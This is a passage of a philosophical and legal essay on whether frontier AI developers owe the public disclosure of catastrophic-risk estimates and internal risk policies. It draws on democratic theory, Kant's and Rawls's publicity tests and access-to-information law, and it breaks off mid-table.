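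Suppose the firm's 2% is correct and three legislators guess 0.4%, 1% and 4.6%. Their guesses are all poor, but the average is exactly 2% because the errors cancel. Now suppose they guess 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% because all three have heard the same reassuring account. The average is 0.4%. The average squared error is about 2.59 and the variance is only about 0.03, so averaging the guesses removes almost none of the error. On Landemore's view, no single citizen has to know much, but citizens as a group must have enough varied information for their mistakes to cancel. If only the firm knows about a danger, everyone else is likely to err in the same direction.

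Theories like these have been criticized for treating anyone who disagrees with the correct answer as simply mistaken. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* makes this criticism of Estlund and argues that sustained disagreement can shed light on matters that people don't yet understand well. This seems right for risks that nobody knows how to measure. If half the firm's safety staff think the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the other half think it is 4%, the public should hear about the split as well as the 2% the firm settled on.

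Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, applied a similar approach to research. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he called science "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that people would choose together after learning what researchers know, what they might discover and what others need. This choice is hypothetical, so science could be well-ordered even if real citizens knew hardly any of this, as long as officials correctly guessed what informed citizens would want. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) Kitcher also required that outsiders be able to recognise and accept the methods researchers use to certify their claims. By that standard, the firm would have to show how it arrived at 2%.

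### The proceduralist challenge

A critic could accept every number in the table and still reject premise 2. On a purely procedural view, democracy is legitimate because it treats people as equals. Each citizen has one vote and the same right to speak, and the resulting law has authority whether or not it is wise. Legislatures have passed many ill-informed laws, and few people think they are free to ignore them. So if 52 members vote down the licensing bill without knowing about the firm's estimate, their decision may be worse, but they still have the right to make it.

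Estlund replies that a coin toss also treats everyone equally and is much cheaper than an election, yet hardly anyone would accept it as a way to make laws. People must therefore want the procedure to have some tendency to get things right. But he thinks a democratic law can have authority even when it is wrong, much as a mistaken verdict still has moral force if the jury trial was properly run.

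This defence of premise 2 is weaker than it looks. A legislature working from the public evidence in the table is right 69% of the time, well above chance. In this model, the vote does no better than chance only when the evidence is also no better than chance, with *q* at 50%. The firm's silence would therefore usually make the vote less wise but still legitimate by Estlund's standard.

His comparison with trials may support the premise better than his standard does. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they suppress material evidence that favours the defendant, even in good faith. A defendant can win a new trial even if the evidence the jury heard made its verdict much more reliable than a coin toss. So a trial's authority seems to depend on how the parties handled the evidence, not only on how accurate such trials tend to be. But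 *Brady* binds the state, which was trying to punish someone. A firm that opposes a licensing bill is arguably more like the defendant, who can stay silent. The comparison therefore gives more support to the idea that withholding evidence can taint a decision than to the idea that a private company has to volunteer what it knows.

### Equality in forming judgments

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives an answer that a proceduralist should find harder to reject, because it starts from equality. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he holds that justice requires institutions to advance people's interests equally. People disagree about what that involves, and he argues that they have a fundamental interest in having their judgments respected when they do. According to a review of *The Constitution of Equality*, he also holds that ordinary people must be able to see that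 their institutions treat them as equals.

One of Christiano's reasons is that people's judgments about the common good tend to favour their own interests, often without their noticing. If only some people's judgments count, the rest will probably live under rules that suit somebody else. In the licensing case, the managers who judged a 2% chance of disaster acceptable would bear much of the cost of a licence. Other people can correct for that bias only if they know what the managers were judging.

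Equal votes are not enough to protect this interest. In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano argued that equality should extend to the resources people use in collective decisions, including those they need to form their views. Someone who controls the facts that others rely on when they vote has more than an equal say, even if everyone has one vote.

The firm's managers are citizens too, and they lobby, testify and vote with knowledge they have kept from everybody else. A proceduralist might point out that the 100 legislators are all equally ignorant, so none of them has been treated as inferior, but this overlooks the inequality between the legislators and the managers. If the firm had never made an estimate, or had lost the only copy, its managers would be as ignorant as the legislators and that inequality would disappear. This is a good reason to limit premise 2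 to ignorance that somebody could remove, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the vote is.

People can't all know the same amount. A legislator who studies AI for a month will know more about it than one who studies it for an afternoon, and a computer science professor will know more than either. This insults no one as long as others could read the same material or hire someone to read it for them. The inequality that matters for Christiano's argument arises when one party controls access to information, particularly if that party has a stake in the result. His argument therefore requires more than a private briefing for a few trusted legislators, but it doesn't require everyone to become an expert.

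### Less wise or less legitimate?

Two versions of the licensing case show how these complaints differ. In one, the firm hides its estimate and the bill fails, but the licensing scheme was badly designed and would not have reduced the risk, so the legislature has made the right decision by luck. In the other, the firm publishes everything it has, the estimate turns out to be far too low, and the bill fails when it should have passed. This decision is worse, but nobody has wronged the legislators, who knew as much as anyone did. If the argument from self-government were only about making wise decisions, the firm would have done more harm to democracy in the second case, but it seems to have done more harm in the first.

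The argument needs the claim about legitimacy, because wisdom is a reason to disclose only when disclosure improves the decision. A firm could rebut an argument from wisdom alone by showing that a competent agency would decide just as well in secret, or that voters would misread the results. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on those facts in the same way. Wisdom still affects how much information is worth publishing and in what form. If voters would take the raw results to mean the opposite of what they show, a proceduralist has no reason to prefer publishing the documents alone to publishing a careful explanation with the data attached.

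Christiano's view also fits the idea that legitimacy comes in degrees. According to his university's summary of *The Constitution of Equality*, he holds that a democracy's authority is weakened when it creates persistent minorities or fails to guarantee everyone a basic minimum. Unequal access to the facts behind a vote could plausibly weaken it too. The defeat of the licensing bill would still stand, but the 48 members who supported it would have a fair complaint about how they lost, even if they later proved wrong about licensing.

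## What do Kant's and Rawls's publicity tests demand of a company's internal risk policies?

The firm in the licensing case must have decided at some point that a 2% chance of disaster was low enough to go ahead. A decision like that usually follows a rule, and publicity is a requirement on rules of this kind. Suppose the firm has three that it has never published:

- a risk ceiling, which lets it release any model whose estimated chance of contributing to a disaster with thousands of deaths is below 3%
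- a rival clause, under which it will relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones
- a secrecy rule, which tells staff to keep the details of the firm's security secret, and to keep the rule itself secret too.

Legislators could dispute the 2% estimate by showing it was inaccurate, but they might object to these rules even if the firm had all its facts right.

### Kant's test

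Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim is "incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle that someone acts on, such as "break a promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive". To apply Kant's test, we imagine that everybody knows the maxim. The maxim is unjust, according to Kant, if the person could then no longer achieve their purpose or if everyone would inevitably oppose them.

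The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's test is narrower than it may sound. It applies to maxims, not individual actions, so it doesn't forbid every secret. It is also hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything, and the public Kant had in mind was an ideal, rational one. The test can only rule maxims out, so a maxim that passes may still be unjust.

One of Kant's own examples shows why that last limit matters. He considers whether a large state may conquer a smaller one whose land divides its territory. Kant argued that the maxim is unjust because, if the large state announced it, small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the territory, and the plan would fail. But a state so strong that nobody dared resist could announce the plan and still carry it out. Kant accepted this, remarking that someone with decidedly superior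 power has no need to conceal his plans. His test therefore rules out the maxim only for states weak enough to be resisted, although the victims of a stronger state are no better off.

The risk ceiling raises the same problem. If publishing the 3% figure would change three votes and get the licensing bill passed, the firm can avoid a licence only by keeping the figure secret. In a country whose legislature would never regulate it, the firm could print the figure in its annual report, and the ceiling would pass Kant's test merely because people there had less power over the firm.

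The firm could also pass the test by making its maxim more general. "Release a model if the chance of disaster is below 3%" might cause an outcry, but "release a model if its benefits outweigh its risks" would bother hardly anyone. Kant didn't say how general a maxim should be, and we can't simply require detail, because a detailed maxim can fail the test without being unjust. "Raid the warehouse at dawn on Tuesday" would fail because announcing it would let the criminals escape, but the raid isn't unjust.

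The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses. If publication would defeat a maxim, that is a sign of injustice only when whatever defeats it has at least some moral justification. The criminals have no good reason to escape, so the raid is fine. Residents would have a good reason to oppose the ceiling if they objected to having no say in a risk to their lives, but not if they had misread 3% as the share of the population that would die. This version gives more sensible answers, but they depend mostly on judging people's objections and rather little on publicity.

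### Secret morality and real publicity

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he compared lying with celibacy. It would be terrible if everyone were celibate, but we can safely tell people that celibacy is permissible, because most will want to marry anyway. But if we told people that they may lie whenever they like, the general feeling against lying would weaken. So a utilitarian might rightly tell a useful lie while keeping quiet about the principle behind it. Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about their view that secrecy can make such actions right.

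The firm's managers could defend a hidden ceiling in much the same way. They might believe that a 2% chance of disaster is worth taking because their model could help cure diseases. They might also fear that a published ceiling of 3% would become the industry norm, and that rivals with less careful estimates would use it to justify models whose true risk was 10%. Like the useful lie, the policy might do good only as long as few others followed it.

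Philosophers still disagree about whether moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer criticized Brad Hooker's moral theory for including this requirement, and Hooker (2010) defended it in *Publicity in morality*.

Sidgwick's argument assumes that the people who keep the secret have better judgement than everyone else, and for a company this is its weakest point. Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) describes the opposite assumption, that ordinary citizens can think about politics without guidance from authorities, as the Enlightenment's article of faith. Luban also argued that even if most people are foolish, secrecy makes sense only if their leaders are less foolish, and that this depends on how leaders get their positions. The firm's managers presumably got theirs by being good at building and selling AI models, which is little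 evidence that they are good at deciding how many lives to risk.

Luban also argued for moving from hypothetical to actual publicity, because he thought the best way to get officials to write policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that the policies would have to. In Kant's version, managers only imagine the public's reaction, and they may well imagine a public that agrees with them. Luban's argument doesn't require them to publish everything at once, because the prospect of a later inquiry may be enough to make them careful. Zinkin (2016) takes the more demanding view that Kant's moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep our maxims secret.

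Actual publicity can also make policies worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that civil servants who expect people to request their documents may discuss awkward matters aloud instead of writing them down. A firm that had to publish its risk ceiling could replace "3%" with "an acceptable level" and agree on the number in a meeting.

### Rawls's levels of publicity

John Rawls treated publicity as a feature of a just society, not only as a thought experiment. He wanted citizens to know the principles that govern them, to know that others know them, and so on. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he distinguished three levels of publicity, which the table applies to the risk ceiling.

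| What Rawls wanted citizens to share | What it would mean for the ceiling |
|---|---|
| The principles themselves | The 3% figure |
| The general beliefs that support the principles | The 2% estimate, how staff arrived at it, and the evidence that safeguards work |
| The full justification, available to anyone who wants it | Why the firm chose 3% and not 1% or 5%, and which benefits it weighed against the deaths |

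The last row is very demanding. In *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), the political philosopher Brian Kogelmann says Rawls's full publicity condition requires everyone in a perfectly just society to have access to *A Theory of Justice*. He adds that the condition can be interpreted in many ways and that insisting on it involves deep trade-offs.

Rawls also wanted principles to be clear enough to follow, and he wanted people to be able to check whether others were following them. "Release a model if its benefits outweigh its risks" is too vague to follow. A 3% ceiling is much clearer, but people can check whether a firm is following it only if someone outside the firm can check the estimates.

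G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, denied that principles of justice must be checkable. He noted that people in wartime Britain felt obliged to "do their bit" although nobody could say exactly how much sacrifice that required. Perhaps we should likewise trust the firm to make a good-faith effort to keep risks low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying that good faith is enough when a principle burdens people little compared with the good it does, but that checking matters more as the relative burden grows. The case for checking seems at least as strong when a mistake would harm other people, as it would here.

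A bigger difficulty is that Rawls applied his principles of justice to society's basic structure, meaning its main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. He didn't expect companies or churches to run their internal affairs by the same principles. So on the most natural reading, his levels of publicity apply to the licensing law and not to the firm's ceiling.

It seems a stretch to call the ceiling the country's de facto standard for catastrophic AI risk while there is no law, because another firm could have a ceiling of 1% or none at all. A better argument is that citizens can't judge whether the basic structure is just without knowing what risks companies accept, since its justice depends partly on how much risk the law lets some citizens impose on others. That gives the state a reason to make firms disclose their ceilings. It doesn't show that the firm wrongs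 anyone by waiting until the law requires disclosure, which is a separate question about private duties.

### Lazar on power that nobody can check

An argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar applies more directly to companies. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He argues that people with power must normally exercise it by proper procedures and must have the right to do so. He also thinks reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions are met.

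In one of Lazar's examples, a town decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. The stranger is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give its constables any authority, because authority partly consists in other people being able to recognise it.

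He also compares authorisation with informed consent, since a community that authorises someone to use power in secret doesn't know what it is agreeing to. In the licensing case, the legislature voted the bill down and so arguably authorised the firm to keep deciding for itself which models were safe to release. But the legislators did not know that the firm would accept a 3% chance of disaster, so their authorisation was not well informed.

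Lazar writes mainly about opaque computer systems, such as algorithms that inform bail decisions, but his argument applies to other kinds of power too. He points out that small effects on individuals can add up to a good deal of power when few people control them. The firm's power can therefore be significant even though the risk to each resident is very small.

Lazar asks less of most private companies than of governments. A government acts in our name, while a company selling a product usually represents no one and has power only because the community permits it. Such a company must still be able to show that it has permission, though the stricter procedural standards may not apply. Sometimes a company does a job on our behalf that a public authority could have done, as when online platforms enforce copyright law. In those cases, Lazar thinks nearly the full standards apply.

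An AI developer that sells a chatbot has its power with our permission. If a legislature relies on developers' own risk ceilings instead of setting one, the developers are doing something closer to a regulator's job, and the case for making them explain their ceilings is much stronger. Lazar requires that explanations be available, and sometimes the community's representatives can receive them in private, so developers would not have to explain every decision to every resident.

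*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, 2024) separates publicity from transparency by the role citizens are playing, which helps clarify how the demand for publicity differs from the argument from self-government. Transparency gives citizens information so that they can take part in making laws, while publicity gives people who are subject to a decision access to the reasons for it. By this distinction, transparency would require giving legislators the 2% estimate, and publicity would require the firm to give its reasons for accepting the risk. A firm could do either without the other. It might explain why it considers a risk acceptable without giving any numbers, or release all its test results without saying what it would do about them.

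Premise 2 depends mostly on transparency, so the democratic reason for disclosure would still hold even if every publicity test failed. In addition, Beckman and colleagues are writing about public authorities, which they think face demands that private actors do not.

### Can power be legitimate if nobody can tell?

Lazar assumes that people can tell whether power is legitimate, at least after the powerful explain themselves. Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that sometimes they can't. He takes legitimacy to include at least a moral permission to coerce people, and asks whether observers of average ability could feasibly find out who has it.

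Brinkmann's direct argument is that extremely unjust power is illegitimate, and that people are sometimes unable to see extreme injustice. To show how injustice can escape notice, he imagines a talented working-class student of colour who drops out of an elite college after persistent but subtle discrimination. The dean sees only "tough love" from the tutors and banter from the other students, and even the student may decide that he lacked talent. Brinkmann thinks whole societies can miss injustice in this way. Some members of societies based on slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to know that their society was unjust, and we are probably missing something comparable about our own.

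His other argument is that the idea of legitimacy serves to criticise the existing order, but that order also affects what people can know. If power could be illegitimate only when its subjects could recognise that it was, a regime could avoid the charge by keeping them confused enough.

Some philosophers reply that the point of legitimacy is to help people with different views support the same government, which seems impossible if they can't tell which government is legitimate. Brinkmann answers that governments can operate on habit, self-interest and fear of punishment without everyone's moral support. He also doubts that stability always matters most. For example, a feminist government that set out to dismantle patriarchy might have a right to rule even if some sexists couldn't recognise that right.

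The direct argument is compatible with Lazar's view that power is legitimate only if people can tell that it is, since slave societies were illegitimate whether or not people could tell. The feminist government is a harder case for him, because it is legitimate and some of its subjects can't know it. Lazar could say that those subjects aren't reasonably competent citizens. But Brinkmann argues that restricting the audience this way either assumes the answer or doesn't help, since people who are reasonable in the ordinary sense also fail to notice injustice. If Brinkmann is right, Lazar's requirement is too strong as a condition on all legitimate power.

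It doesn't follow that the firm may hide its ceiling. Brinkmann's argument is about what people are unable to find out, but legislators could easily understand "3%" if the firm told them. He even opens with a conscript who has to fight in a war that is just for reasons only top politicians and diplomats know, and he calls this morally troubling.

Still, his argument makes it harder to dismiss instrumentalism, the view that power belongs with whoever would use it to produce the best results. An instrumentalist could say a secret ceiling is legitimate if it saves the most lives. Luban's point about how leaders get their positions gives outsiders a reason to doubt that the managers chose well, but it wouldn't persuade someone who already knew the managers had chosen well. For that person, the case against secrecy would have to rest on equality, as Christiano's does.

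### The case for closed doors

Kogelmann objects that publicity can do harm even when people can understand what they learn. Kogelmann's *Secret Government* argues that many defences of transparency in government are weak, and that even the compelling ones are matched by equally strong drawbacks. A review from the Independent Institute describes the book as extending to government an argument for secrecy in voting and political donations. If donations are anonymous, nobody can punish the donor, and a donor who wants favours can't prove to the politician that the money was theirs. A secret vote in a legislature could have a similar effect, because a lobbyist couldn't tell whether a legislator had kept a promise.

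Some evidence suggests that openness can also make discussion worse. James Madison thought that delegates to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 changed their minds more freely because they met in secret. If they had committed themselves publicly, he believed, they would have felt bound to keep their original positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites research on central banks in which Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that publicity made expert advisers less likely to voice dissent, because they were concerned about their careers.

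This is a good reason not to publish transcripts of the firm's safety meetings. A junior engineer who thinks the chance of disaster is 4% may keep quiet if her name will appear beside the figure. But the firm could keep the meeting private and still publish the ceiling, the reasons for it and an anonymous range of staff estimates. The political theorist Jon Elster recommended a similar mixture for writing constitutions, with private committees followed by public debate in the full assembly. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, likewise treats secrecy and transparency as complementary and defends concealment in some contexts, including deliberation and dissent.

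Kogelmann's argument about lobbying helps the firm less. Secret votes and anonymous donations work by keeping information from people who would use it to buy influence or punish opponents. In the licensing case, the firm is itself a lobbyist, and by keeping its ceiling secret it withholds information from the legislators it is trying to influence.

### The rival clause

The effect of publishing the rival clause depends on what would trigger it. Kant asked whether small states may attack a neighbour just because it has grown strong enough to threaten them. He answered that announcing this maxim would only bring on the danger sooner, since the stronger state would strike first. A clause that let the firm relax its safeguards merely because it suspected a rival was about to relax its own would have a similar problem, since a rival that read the clause would have a reason to relax them sooner.

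A clause that required proof that the rival had already released a weaker model would do better. It might even need publicity, because it can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Kant's second principle is that maxims that need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. This seems much too generous, since terrorists also need publicity for their threats to work. Here, the public would bear the risk if deterrence failed and both firms cut their safeguards.

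Companies can publish clauses like this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks from its models. The company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

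Under Rawls's levels of publicity, people would need to know the clause's wording, how the firm establishes what its rival has done, and whether the firm restores its safeguards if the rival restores its own. Without a provision for restoring them, one false alarm could permanently lower standards at both firms. On Lazar's view, the community or its representatives should be able to find out whether the firm has used the clause and whether the conditions for using it were met.

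The clause may matter more than the ceiling to the argument from self-government. Legislators would learn from it that the firm's safeguards could become as weak as those of its least careful competitor. No single firm can easily solve that problem, but a legislature can set a minimum standard for all firms.

### The secrecy rule

A company can easily defend keeping security details secret, because it can say openly that it won't publish its passwords or a map of its server rooms, and any sensible public would agree. Secrecy is harder to defend when the rule itself is secret, as Sidgwick thought his view of secrecy should be.

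American freedom-of-information law allows something close to this. An agency can give a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists because either answer would reveal too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this practice can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the permitted grounds for secrecy and there are procedures to check how officials use them. People then know that the agency may hide things and for what kinds of reason, even though they don't know what it is hiding.

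The firm could follow that model by publishing a short rule under which it withholds details that would help an attacker and has an outside auditor review what it withholds. Attackers would learn almost nothing, since they already assume the firm has secrets. Redactions can work similarly. The notice on METR's assessment of Anthropic at least let readers ask whether the reason for the redactions was good enough.

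If a company's rule on what to disclose is secret, staff could use it to withhold an embarrassing test result by calling it a security detail, and nobody outside would know that anything was missing. Lazar would allow the company to explain sensitive matters to the community's representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks armed forces should. But a legislative committee can't ask for such a briefing if it doesn't know there is anything to explain.

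## Do transparency duties bind private companies as well as governments?

If a government department had produced the 2% estimate, citizens of most democracies could at least request it, and the department would need a legal reason to refuse. Officials act on the public's behalf, spend its taxes and can fine or jail people who disobey them, so the public can ask what they know. *Access to Environmental Information from Private Entities* (Zuluaga Madrid, 2017) quotes a 2002 African human rights declaration that describes public bodies as holding information "not for themselves but as custodians of the public good". People don't usually need a special reason to ask. In *Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006), discussed in *The Human Right to Information and Transparency* (Klaaren, 2013), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that people could obtain state-held information without proving a personal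 interest in it.

The firm in the licensing case is nobody's agent in this sense. Its managers answer to shareholders, its money comes from customers and investors, and it can't arrest anyone. The traditional view, as Calland describes it in *Non-State Actors & Multilateral Actors*, is that a private company's information belongs to the company, which has no duty to disclose it. One reply is that early corporations such as the Dutch East India Company received state charters to do work that was supposed to promote the general welfare, and that limited liability was a privilege granted along with that work. But a family bakery may have limited liability too, and nobody thinks it must show the public its internal memos. The history shows at most that legislatures may attach conditions to limited liability.

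### Public functions and public power

Companies that do the government's work are the easiest to bring under a duty of openness. In 2000 Johannesburg decided to privatise its water supply, through a chain of companies that ended with the multinational Suez. An activist asked for the winning bid, the evaluations of it and the minutes of meetings, and the organisations involved refused. In an affidavit, the activist argued that residents who disliked the service could not vote out the people running it, so they needed another way to hold those people to account.

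Many lawyers accept this reasoning. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that the right to information may extend beyond public bodies to other organisations when they carry out public functions. In *Privatisation and Public Access to Information in the United Kingdom*, Ferguson (2019) argues on democratic grounds for extending British disclosure duties to private bodies that deliver public services or perform "functions of a public nature".

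This argument applies to only some of what a frontier AI developer does. If a welfare office uses the developer's model to screen claims, the public should be able to get the error rates and complaints it could have requested if the office had screened them itself. The argument would not entitle the public to the 2% estimate, because the next model isn't yet doing anything for the government. Lazar's point about companies that stand in for a regulator could extend the argument to developers that set their own safety standards. However, a legislature that votes down a bill hasn't clearly delegated the setting of those standards to anyone.

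Another argument for binding companies is based on their power. According to Peltz-Steele's *Access to Information in the Private Sector* (2019), the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 helped to rebalance power between the people and a growing administrative state. Since then, much power has moved to corporations, which the Act does not bind. If officials owed openness because they were powerful, corporations arguably now owe it too.

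It is hard to say when a company's power is comparable to a government's, and the argument from power seems to require both too much and too little disclosure from AI developers. If the firm did resemble a government, people could ask for its budgets, contracts and correspondence, most of which have no bearing on the risk of disaster. But the argument would not apply to a start-up with 40 employees and no political influence, even if it trained a model with the same 2% risk.

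Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of government secrecy, used the term "structural pluralism" for the spread of public authority across many kinds of organisation. In a passage Calland quotes, he observed that authority had moved from familiar bureaucracies into "quasi-governmental and private bodies", so the old system of controls no longer fitted. He proposed considering which of people's interests secrecy damages, instead of what kind of organisation keeps the secret. On this approach, a private company could have a duty to disclose information that people needed to exercise their rights.

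### The South African rule

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to information held by private parties as well as the state. Section 32(1)(a) covers any information the state holds, and section 32(1)(b) covers information another person holds if it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". Peltz-Steele traces the rule on private parties to apartheid, when private companies were partners in the state's abuses. Courts have since applied that rule to matters ranging from family business disputes to conservation, though they have struggled to define "required" and "rights".

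The court case most relevant to self-government is *My Vote Counts NPC v Minister of Justice and Correctional Services*, decided by the Constitutional Court of South Africa in 2018. My Vote Counts, a campaign group, had asked political parties to name their private donors. Some refused, relying on the Promotion of Access to Information Act, which puts section 32 of the Constitution into effect. The group then challenged the Act.

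Chief Justice Mogoeng, writing for the majority, began with the wording of section 32. In his reading, "another person" could include a party or a candidate, who could "hold" information in any form, even in memory. "Required" meant that the person asking had to show that they reasonably needed the information to exercise or protect a particular right, which would rule out spurious requests.

The right in this case was the right to vote and make political choices, which section 19 protects. The court held that section 19 implies an informed vote, because people should not vote "blindly or without proper reflection". It reasoned that private funders often give money strategically, so a voter who knows who they are can better predict whose favours a candidate will return in office. Parties therefore couldn't choose what to reveal.

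The court also required parties to record and preserve the information, because a right to see records would be of little use if parties could avoid keeping them or destroy them before anyone asked. It accepted that many voters would never look at the records, but considered this irrelevant. It said journalists, academics and rival parties should have access too, partly so that they could inform everyone else. Those who didn't need the records to vote could rely on freedom of expression, which includes a right to receive and impart information.

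The court found the Act inadequate because it left out independent candidates and some parties, made people fill in a laborious form and pay a fee, and let parties refuse requests on the grounds of commercial harm or promises of confidentiality. The court gave Parliament 18 months to fix these problems.

Justice Froneman agreed with the result but added that the right to vote is in a sense "the whole citizenry's right", and that treating it only as an individual right diminishes participatory democracy. His reasoning is very close to the argument that democratic self-government is a reason for disclosure, and the case was about information that private organisations held.

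### From party donors to the 2% estimate

Suppose the licensing dispute took place in South Africa during an election campaign, and a journalist asked the firm for its estimate. The firm would count as "another person" holding the estimate. If the parties disagreed about licensing, the estimate could also affect how people voted.

But *My Vote Counts* concerned information about the people seeking office. The court's reasoning would clearly cover a donation from the firm to a party, but it would less clearly cover the estimate, even if the estimate was why the firm wanted to block the bill. Elections also involve dozens of issues. If voters could demand everything relevant to any of them, section 32 would open up much of what companies know about drug prices, mine safety and bank loans. The court warned against reading the section as a blanket entitlement.

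A campaign group might have a stronger claim than an ordinary voter. Section 19 also protects campaigning for a political cause, and the court noted that people need information to do this. A group that supported the licensing bill could argue that it needed the estimate to make its case and that only the firm could supply it. A judge might still decide that the estimate was useful but not required, since the group had campaigned without it.

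The journalist could also rely on section 24 of the constitution, which gives everyone a right to an environment that isn't harmful to their health or well-being. A disaster with thousands of deaths would threaten that right more directly than it would threaten the right to vote. But the request would then rest on each person's own safety, so if it succeeded, it would succeed on the autonomy ground.

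The duty to keep records applies only partly to AI. A political party's treasurer just has to write down who gave what, whereas somebody has to investigate a model before there is a risk estimate to record. If the duty covered only existing estimates, a careful firm that had estimated a 2% risk would have to disclose it, while a careless firm that had never looked would have nothing to disclose. A legislature could solve this by requiring developers to assess their models, but the court's reasoning about records doesn't extend to such a requirement.

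The firm would probably also have better reasons for secrecy than the parties did. The court saw no compelling reason to keep donors secret, but some of the evidence behind an estimate of catastrophic risk could help an attacker, and a court would have to take that seriously.

### Colombia, Aarhus and the United States

Few countries go as far as South Africa. Zuluaga Madrid treats it and Colombia as the best examples of a rights-based approach to private information, and notes similar provisions in Kenya and Rwanda. Article 23 of Colombia's constitution lets people petition the authorities in the general interest or their own. The legislature may extend this right to petitions to private organisations to guarantee fundamental rights, but the article doesn't mention the general interest there. A Colombian who thought the firm's model endangered her life would therefore seem to have a stronger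 claim to the estimate than one who wanted it for a public debate.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty negotiated mostly among European states, covers access to environmental information, public participation in decisions and access to justice. It applies directly to public authorities, including some private bodies with public functions. It requires governments only to "encourage" other companies whose activities significantly affect the environment to inform the public. But governments must also ensure that public authorities receive enough information about such activities, which people can then request. Authorities can withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, but not information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

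Most AI risks fall outside the treaty, but a legislature could copy the arrangement by making developers report to an agency and letting the public request the reports. Nobody would then have to decide whether a developer is a public body. However, the agency may withhold the reports. Zuluaga Madrid describes a case in which Czech authorities refused to release mostly technical information about a nuclear plant. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, finding that security, health and other people's interests justified it.

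American law is narrower still. The Freedom of Information Act binds federal agencies. According to Calland, courts have generally declined to apply it to private entities, so an agency can shield records by delegating its work. State courts vary. In Georgia, a private company that drove pupils to Atlanta's public schools tried to withhold its drivers' records and lost. Peltz-Steele would like American law to draw on South Africa's. He argues that the difference between public and private justifies different terms of access but not an absolute barrier.

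Some American statutes, such as the one that created the Toxics Release Inventory, require companies to disclose a good deal of information. Calland points out that a crisis or disaster prompted nearly all of these laws, and he considers their philosophical basis uncertain.

### Imposing a risk on everyone

Many transparency duties on private companies plausibly rest on the principle that people who expose others to a serious danger should tell them about it. This principle applies even if the company doesn't resemble a government. For example, a landowner who applies to build a dam above a town has to submit surveys of the rock. He has this duty, even though he doesn't act on the town's behalf, because the dam could drown its residents and he knows things about the site that they don't.

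A duty to disclose risks seems reasonable only when the danger is large, people can't easily avoid it, and the person creating it knows something important that the public doesn't. Drivers also impose risks on strangers, but they don't owe the public regular reports. They fail to meet at least the last condition, since everyone knows roughly how dangerous driving is. A frontier developer with a private estimate like the firm's meets all three conditions, and so does the start-up with 40 employees.

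This argument fits frontier AI developers better than the others do. It also requires less disclosure than the argument from power. A developer would have to disclose how likely a disaster is, how bad it could be, how well the safeguards work and how it knows these things, but not its salaries or next year's product plans.

On its own, though, the argument supports the autonomy ground, because it gives everyone in danger a claim to the firm's information, whether or not they belong to the electorate. It supports the democratic ground only when combined with premise 1. The firm then owes the electorate its information because the electorate has to decide what the firm may do.

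### Trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Few people would want to force Coca-Cola to publish its recipe, because companies would have less reason to invest in new products if rivals could copy them at once. Calland argues that the public's interest in innovation, rather than the company's private ownership, justifies this secrecy. If so, a disclosure law can weigh a company's secrecy against other public interests, as freedom-of-information laws often do with government secrecy.

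Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI said in its complaint that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that forced disclosure violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

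The objection is weaker for risk estimates than for training data. A rival who read the figure of 2% would learn very little about how to build the model. Publishing it might still cost the firm a lot of money if legislators voted for licensing or customers left. But trade secrecy is supposed to protect companies from copying, and these losses would come from people learning that the product was dangerous.

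Unlike the figure itself, the evidence behind it might help competitors, because a detailed account of how testers got the model to design a pathogen might show how the firm trained it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. The firm could reasonably publish the figure with a summary of the evidence and show the rest only to an auditor, as with its security details.

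### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also object that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends heavily on which of three standards the court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
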